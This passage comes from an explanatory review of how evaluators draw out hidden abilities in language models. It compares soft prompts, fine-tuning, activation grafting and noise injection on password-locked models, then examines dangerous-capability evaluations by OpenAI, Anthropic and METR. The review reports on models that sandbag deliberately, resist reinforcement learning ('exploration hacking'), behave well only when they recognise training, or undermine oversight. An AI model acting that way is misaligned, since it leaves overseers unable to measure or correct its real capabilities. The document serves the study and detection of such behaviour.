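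h − (h·v)v + t·v.

This replaces the current value along v with the honest value. In one small model, the locked value was about −28 and the honest value about 68. As the researchers raised the value, accuracy stayed low, then rose sharply around 31, roughly 61% of the way from the locked value to the honest one. Setting the value to zero often failed because zero is below this threshold. Le and colleagues think earlier steering methods failed for a similar reason, since they added a vector without making sure the value reached the right level.

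Researchers tested grafting on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, changing at most five layers in each. On multiple-choice questions not used to find the directions, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Grafting also worked on three models that specialized in programming, but it recovered only 39% of the gap on a general model with a programming lock.

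The same edit applies to every question, so it can't supply individual answers. In some models, directions that Le and colleagues found with school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. School science examples could hardly have taught the models this knowledge, so they must already have had it.

However, the method requires some examples of the model answering honestly, which Le and colleagues obtained by using the password. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough, but a version that found the direction without the password recovered only about 28%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how these locks work than about how well an evaluator could undo one without the password.

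### Soft prompts and fine-tuning on the same locked model

Le and colleagues also ran what seems to be the only published comparison of a soft prompt and fine-tuning on the same locked model, a circuit-broken Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. A soft prompt shared across all questions recovered at most 2% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. With the password, the model still came within 4 percentage points of the original model's accuracy, so the capability was intact.

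Le and colleagues suggest that circuit-breaking scrambles the vectors again each time the model runs, which undoes any fixed change made earlier in the network. This may explain why grafting failed, but it can't be a general reason why soft prompts fail, because the password is also a fixed change to the input and it works. Unless the soft prompt was too short or in the wrong position, a working soft prompt existed and the search missed it. The paper doesn't give the prompt's length or how long the search ran, so it is hard to judge how serious the failure was.

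The result also shows that fine-tuning can fail to elicit a capability that a known text prompt elicits. Le and colleagues note that other researchers have broken circuit-breaking defences by optimizing a separate embedding for each input. Researchers have also used optimized embeddings to recover supposedly unlearned knowledge, although Chen and colleagues' experiments with random strings show that such embeddings can themselves supply the text that the model produces.

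No published study seems to have compared soft prompts with fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models. Such a study could use the locked models that researchers have already released. It should use the same demonstrations for both methods, place the soft vectors where the password would go, and test both methods on new questions. It should also try several starting points and prompt lengths, including the length of the password.

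One run should start from the password's own embeddings. If the score starts high and stays high, the software can represent a working prompt and the loss doesn't push the search away from it. The study should also include a LoRA update with the same number of trained parameters as the soft prompt. Researchers should run every method on a model that never had the skill, such as the weak model that the locked one imitates, because any improvement there would have to come from teaching the skill.

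The most useful result would be how often the soft prompt search fails on locks that fine-tuning can undo. There is some reason to expect failures, because grafting showed that accuracy can stay flat until an internal value crosses a threshold, and a search that starts far below the threshold might get little guidance from the gradient. But the loss can fall before accuracy rises, so the search might still succeed. Even if it succeeded on all 20 of 20 independently trained locks of the same kind, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for repeated searches.

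### Does fine-tuning reveal a skill or teach it?

When a model improves after fine-tuning, an evaluator without a password score for comparison can't easily tell how much of the skill the model already had. The Oak result shows that the problem remains even with a password. Several kinds of evidence can help.

The number of parameters that training changes limits how much new information it can add to a model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap to full fine-tuning, with similar results across model families, sizes and types of task, including for models trained to reason. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store 1,600 bits. The answers to 1,000 four-option questions take 2,000 bits, so the update couldn't store a full answer key of that size, let alone a method for solving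 new problems. Most of the improvement must therefore draw on what the model already had.

But part of that improvement could be due to the answer format, as in Erkan and colleagues' benchmarks, and a few hundred bits would be plenty to describe a format. The updates that recovered 95% of the gap were much larger. Ten thousand parameters can hold 20 kilobytes, enough for many facts, so that result is weaker evidence that the skill was already present. The study also used models with no deliberately hidden abilities, so there was no password score to compare against.

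The number of examples is informative for a similar reason. A locked model has two ways of answering, and choosing between them takes only one bit of information. More generally, Donoway and colleagues explain that one example can identify the right rule among many that a model already has. An example that rules out all but one of 1,024 equally likely rules removes 10 bits of uncertainty.

Teaching many separate facts is slower. If a task depends on 100 facts and each example shows one at random, seeing all 100 takes about 519 examples on average. In Donoway and colleagues' simplified model, the information gained per example rises as the examples approach full coverage and then falls. Eliciting an existing skill should instead produce most of the gain at the start. In controlled experiments in *Bits That Count*, patterns like these depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

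Learning an answer format also causes a rapid early gain, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The result also depends on the training method, and changing the learning rate can alter it even with the same model and data. Some skills are also quick to teach. In the auditing game, one tic-tac-toe game was enough because the opponent never changed its moves.

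Another approach is to train on examples that couldn't teach the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from the weak model that the locked models were imitating, and scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The models couldn't have learned to perform better from those answers, so training must have weakened the lock. The effect disappeared on MMLU when the lock was built a different way.

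Random noise can't teach a model a skill either. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random numbers to models' weights and looked for improvements. The best noisy versions of a password-locked DeepSeek model scored about five times as high on school mathematics problems as the locked model. Noise didn't improve the same model's score at all when it had the password.

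In later tests, the method was much less reliable. Noise recovered at most 3% of the gap in Le and colleagues' eleven password-locked models. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times where it was not. A large improvement from noise is good evidence that a model was underperforming, but a lack of improvement is very weak evidence that it was not.

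Improvement on tasks unlike the training example is also useful evidence of a hidden capability. Cedar, for example, got better at tic-tac-toe after training on a science question. This evidence isn't decisive, because the benign comparison model gained 10 points on reasoning puzzles after training on one programming transcript. That model could have had an unused ability that nobody had deliberately hidden, or the training could have taught it to work more carefully.

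### When models resist reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the natural choice when nobody can write good demonstrations, but it only works if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose the method compares eight attempts at each problem and rewards the better ones. If the model succeeds on one attempt in ten, it will solve about 57% of problems at least once. If it succeeds on one attempt in a million, that falls to fewer than one problem in 100,000, so the method has almost nothing to reward.

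In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can prevent reinforcement learning from revealing its abilities. They trained models to underperform deliberately on selected tasks in biosecurity and AI research. These models kept their scores low throughout reinforcement learning, while their performance on related tasks stayed intact. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary examples of good work then quickly restored the hidden abilities.

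Reinforcement learning had mostly recovered the hidden capabilities of Greenblatt and colleagues' earlier models. Those models imitated a weaker model that still made real attempts and sometimes succeeded, whereas Jang and colleagues trained theirs to avoid success. The difference supports the view that reinforcement learning depends on how often the model produces something worth rewarding. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on this because the good answers come from outside the model. A soft prompt trained on demonstrations would have the same advantage, but one trained only on rewards would not.

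The researchers had to train this resistance into the models. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models sometimes reason about holding back during training if they learn enough about the situation, but have little tendency to act on it. A flat score during reinforcement learning is therefore usually more likely to mean the task is too hard, but it can't show that the ability is absent.

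### Why trained-in locks may be easier to undo

Most of these locks came from briefly fine-tuning a model that already had the skill. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning only slightly changes a network's internal computations. If so, a little more fine-tuning might easily undo the lock, but it might be less effective against underperformance that developed over long training.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with small transformers of 18 million parameters. The models learned to apply simple functions to short lists of digits, and the lock hid half of the 32 functions. Some models learned the skill first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as many demonstrations. Locks trained on more data were also harder to undo. Even so, a small number of demonstrations was enough to undo every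 lock.

Greenblatt and colleagues also suggest that a hidden skill may be unusually easy to find in a locked model, because its developers have just trained the model to do that task well. In a real model, the skill might be one of many rarely used abilities, and a few examples might not be enough to single it out. This concern applies equally to accidental failures of elicitation and deliberate sandbagging.

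A model that decides to underperform because of its goals could also behave differently from one with a simple trigger. Taylor and colleagues warn that it might perform well whenever it recognizes that it is in training, leaving nothing for training to correct, and underperform elsewhere. They also note that such a model might have to reason about when and how to underperform, which could help evaluators detect it.

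Le and colleagues found that how a capability was hidden affects how to recover it. The direction that unlocked password-trained models recovered little performance in models that had only been instructed to underperform, and the direction from the instructed models recovered almost nothing in the password-trained ones. Grafting worked on models that had learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning when they answered with a single letter, but it failed in three of four runs when they wrote their answers out. Le and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested the method on sandbagging that arose on its own.

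A password-locked model always has a text prompt that unlocks its hidden capability, namely the password. A capability hidden for other reasons might have no such prompt, and fine-tuning might be the only way to find it.

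## How dangerous capability evaluations elicit, and what they can claim

Developers use dangerous capability evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. They often set a threshold in advance, and a score below it counts in favour of release. Such a score is also a null result, so its strength as evidence depends on how hard the evaluators tried to raise it.

### How developers and public bodies try to raise a score

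A model that declines harmful requests may score zero on a test of knowledge it has. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with every request. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to testing a version that almost never refuses, using the best available scaffolds. OpenAI also commits to fine-tuning the model if the company plans to release the weights. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in mid-2025 also called for testing models without safety training, and for taking into account the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

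Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its Frontier Safety Framework with "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning that a model could reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. A margin helps when elicitation underestimates a model's score by a few points, but not by forty.

Companies that sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could do. The Code gives fine-tuning and prompt engineering as examples. None of these four documents describes using soft prompts.

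Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute recommend that developers fine-tune models on correct demonstrations of the test itself to remove any sandbagging. Their auditing game also suggests that a helpful-only model is not enough, because a model can agree to every request and still answer badly on purpose. Training on a correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' performance, but training them to stop refusing did not.

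The game also showed how little testers could do without training the models. In the first phase, they were not allowed to train the models or use gradients. They spent up to 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three benign ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of an open-weight model

OpenAI has published the most detailed example of fine-tuning for this purpose. In 2025 it was preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone retrain the model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a rigorous assessment should therefore include the changes an attacker could feasibly make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with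 technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

They relied mainly on reinforcement learning.

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and general abilities stayed intact.
2. For biology, they trained the model to answer questions with the help of a web browser. The training data included material from experts and laboratory protocols into which another model, OpenAI's o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.
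3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles with a terminal and a browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

In biology, scores rose substantially. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert level of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. Compared with o3, it was one point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

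In cybersecurity, training made little difference. The score on professional puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches.

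Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions, and a scaffold in which the model chose the best of several next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles at least once. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

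OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level in either area. In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The study by Wallace and colleagues comes much closer to establishing the claim about weight changes than a soft prompt search could. They describe no soft prompt search, and they had little reason to run one on a model with published weights.

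It still isn't a certificate. Wallace and colleagues warn that their training data were small and contained no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws, and that better scaffolds might have raised the scores. An attacker could also continue the original training on the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out, though some evidence suggests this would not bring quick gains. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction.

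The comparison with o3 also relies on OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below the High level, which means a model that does worse than o3 should be below it as well. If elicitation had missed something in o3, the error would carry over to the assessment of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models too, but they had not fine-tuned those models, which may be more capable than their scores suggest.

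The biology run is a partial positive control for the cybersecurity run because it shows that the same training method can raise scores. However, most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and from browsing, neither of which helped with hacking. A better control would be a copy of gpt-oss with a known hacking skill locked behind a password. If the same training recovered that skill, the small gain in cybersecurity would be stronger evidence that the model had little hidden hacking ability left to elicit.

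### When the tests are too easy

Elicitation can't establish an upper limit if the model succeeds at the hardest tasks available. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

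Anthropic faced a similar problem earlier in the year. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they were no longer informative. According to METR, Anthropic's February risk report therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A stronger search for prompts would not have fixed this, because the tests no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones.

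### What METR's October 2026 review implies for elicitation

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". These are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control its models, and would include sandbagging without being noticed. Anthropic lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

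In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training mattered less to their judgement. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

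If limited capabilities are the main reason for thinking a model is safe, a capability the tests missed weakens the whole argument. The tests also risk being circular, because a model that is good at undermining oversight could deliberately do badly on the tests for that skill. Fine-tuning on demonstrations the model didn't produce partly avoids this problem.

The October review did not test elicitation directly. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

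In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Even with extensive internal data, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

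### What outside evaluators can do with their access

Much outside testing still happens through an API, which lets programs send text to a model and receive its replies. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning.

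This kind of access is good for testing text prompts, tools and scaffolds. Visible reasoning may also reveal that a model is planning to underperform. A soft prompt search also needs gradients, and fine-tuning needs permission to run training jobs. Nordby therefore recommends soft prompts mainly for developers and the outside evaluators they authorize.

Independent evaluators have recently gained much wider access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would receive "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. For elicitation, it matters most whether such evaluators can also train the models, since reading internal documents is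 no substitute.

A developer could allow both kinds of search without sharing the weights. The evaluator would supply the examples, the scoring method and the settings, and the developer would run the search on its own computers and return the scores and training logs. To check that the search works, the evaluator could ask for the same run on a locked model.

Publication can be harder to arrange than access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. A null result loses much of its value if readers can't see how thorough the search was. But disclosing the number of restarts or the length of a soft prompt probably wouldn't help a competitor much.

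### Text users, fine-tuning customers and people with the weights

An evaluator has to decide whose abilities the test should represent. The table compares three groups and gives, for each, the claim that would rule out the dangerous behaviour.

| Who might misuse the model | Claim the evaluator needs | What a failed soft prompt search adds | What failed fine-tuning adds | What neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
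| Users who can send only text | No text prompt works | Evidence against text prompts of the same length and position, if the search works on a control | Often stronger evidence that the skill is absent, though a prompt can work where fine-tuning fails | Tools, scaffolds, long conversations |
| Customers of a fine-tuning service | No text prompt works, before or after any training the service allows | Some evidence about the original model, none about retrained ones | Direct evidence, if the evaluator trained at least as well as a customer could | Tools, scaffolds, better training data |
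| Anyone who holds the weights | No text prompt, soft prompt or affordable weight change works | Very little, because these people can also retrain the model | Direct evidence, up to the budget and methods the evaluator tried | Tools, scaffolds, larger training runs, future methods |

Fine-tuning a model is a useful test even when its users can only type prompts. Fine-tuning often recovers hidden skills, so its failure makes it less likely that some untried prompt would work. If fine-tuning succeeds, the evaluator still has to find out whether a prompt could do the same.

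The evaluator can test tools and scaffolds separately, but should ideally also combine them with fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with browsing. Adding up the separate gains could be misleading because, for example, a model might be unable to use a search engine well until it is trained to.

### An invented case with a 60% threshold

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model for dangerous knowledge with 200 questions and has decided that a score of 60% would require stronger safeguards. The model scores 30% with the best text prompt, 34% with the best soft prompt, and 70% after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations. None of the 200 questions appeared in the training examples, and the evaluator used other questions to choose the prompts and the final version of the model.

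With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about six or seven points, so the soft prompt's four-point advantage could be due to chance. The fine-tuned model's score, however, is above the threshold even at the lower end of its margin of error.

If the developer publishes the weights, the model is over the threshold, because an attacker could run the same fine-tuning. This holds whatever the soft prompt result, and whether fine-tuning revealed the knowledge or taught it. The conclusion might change if the demonstrations came from specialists whom an attacker couldn't recruit. The evaluator should then repeat the training with material an attacker could realistically get. If the score stayed below 60%, the original result would reflect the specialists' help more than the danger of releasing the model.

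With a fine-tuning service, the answer depends on what the service allows. The evaluator should submit the same demonstrations in the way an ordinary customer would. If the service accepts them and the model reaches 70%, the model is over the threshold. If a filter rejects them, the evaluator should try disguising the data, since an attacker would too.

Users who can send only text are the hardest case. The scores of 30% and 34% suggest that they can't reach the threshold, but the score of 70% shows that the model needs only a small amount of training to reach it. The model may have had the knowledge all along, with both searches missing a prompt that would elicit it. Four control runs would help test this.

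| Control run | Result that would raise concern about text users | Result that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the fine-tuning demonstrations into a text prompt | The score passes 60%, which settles the matter | The score stays near 30% |
| Have experts regrade the original answers for content | Many were correct but in the wrong format | Most were wrong |
| Fine-tune a similar model that is known to lack the knowledge | It improves little, so the demonstrations probably don't teach it | It also reaches about 70%, so they probably do |
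| Run the soft prompt search on a locked model | It recovers little of the hidden performance | It recovers most of it |

The last run also gives a rough way to interpret the 34%. Suppose the search typically recovers a share s of the performance that ordinary text prompts miss. The soft prompt gained four points over the text prompt, so the best score any prompt could reach would be about

30 + 4/s.

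If the search recovers 80% of the hidden performance in locked models, the estimate is 35%, far below the threshold. If it recovers 10%, the estimate is 70%, the same as after fine-tuning. The estimate passes 60% if the search recovers less than about 13%, and in the one published comparison on a locked model, a soft prompt recovered at most 2%. The calculation assumes that the knowledge is hidden in much the same way as in the locked models, and it ignores the margin of error on the four points, but it shows how much the meaning of a score can depend on the quality of the search.

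If the developer has to decide before these results are available, it should act as if the model were over the threshold. It might then add safeguards against a capability that no text prompt can elicit, but when the threshold concerns severe harm, that mistake is usually less serious than omitting safeguards that were needed.

Suppose fine-tuning had also stopped at 36%. The model would be well below the threshold for all three groups, provided the training had worked on a control and was at least as good as an attacker's. The soft prompt result would add a little reassurance about text users, and the 24-point gap would leave some margin for better tools or training data.

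### What a report of a failed search should state

A reader needs enough detail to tell which prompts the search covered and how likely it was to find one that works. A report of a null result should give

- every prompt length tried, and whether the prompt came before or after the question,
- the size of the vectors at the start and end of training, and any limit on it,
- the number of restarts, how the starting points were chosen, and the result of each run,
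- the number and source of the training examples, and whether the answers came from people, the model itself or a stronger model,
- the loss, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and whether the loss was still falling at the end,
- the score on new questions with its margin of error, next to the best text prompt's score on the same questions,
- the result of fine-tuning on the same examples,
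- the result of a positive control on a capability known to be present,
- the tools and scaffolds that the model could use.

Training can make the vectors in a soft prompt much longer, so if a report gives only their starting values, readers can't tell how far the search went beyond ordinary text. For the chat model TinyLlama, for example, Nordby drew each number in the starting prompt at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. TinyLlama's vectors have 2,048 numbers, so each one started with a length of about 4.5.

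Evaluators should report the score from every restart, because the best score alone doesn't show how much the runs differed. Twenty runs that all end near 34% suggest that this procedure can't get much higher. If one run reaches 34% and the rest stay near 10%, another twenty might well find a higher score.

For the invented model, a report could state the main finding this way: "We trained soft prompts of 1, 16, 64 and 256 vectors, placed either before or after the question, with 20 restarts for each combination of length and position. We limited each vector to twice the length of the longest token embedding and trained on 500 examples until the loss stopped falling. The best prompt scored 34% on 200 new questions. In a locked copy of the model, the same search recovered 85% of the hidden performance." Without the last sentence, a reader couldn't tell whether the 34% reflects the limits of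 the model or of the search.
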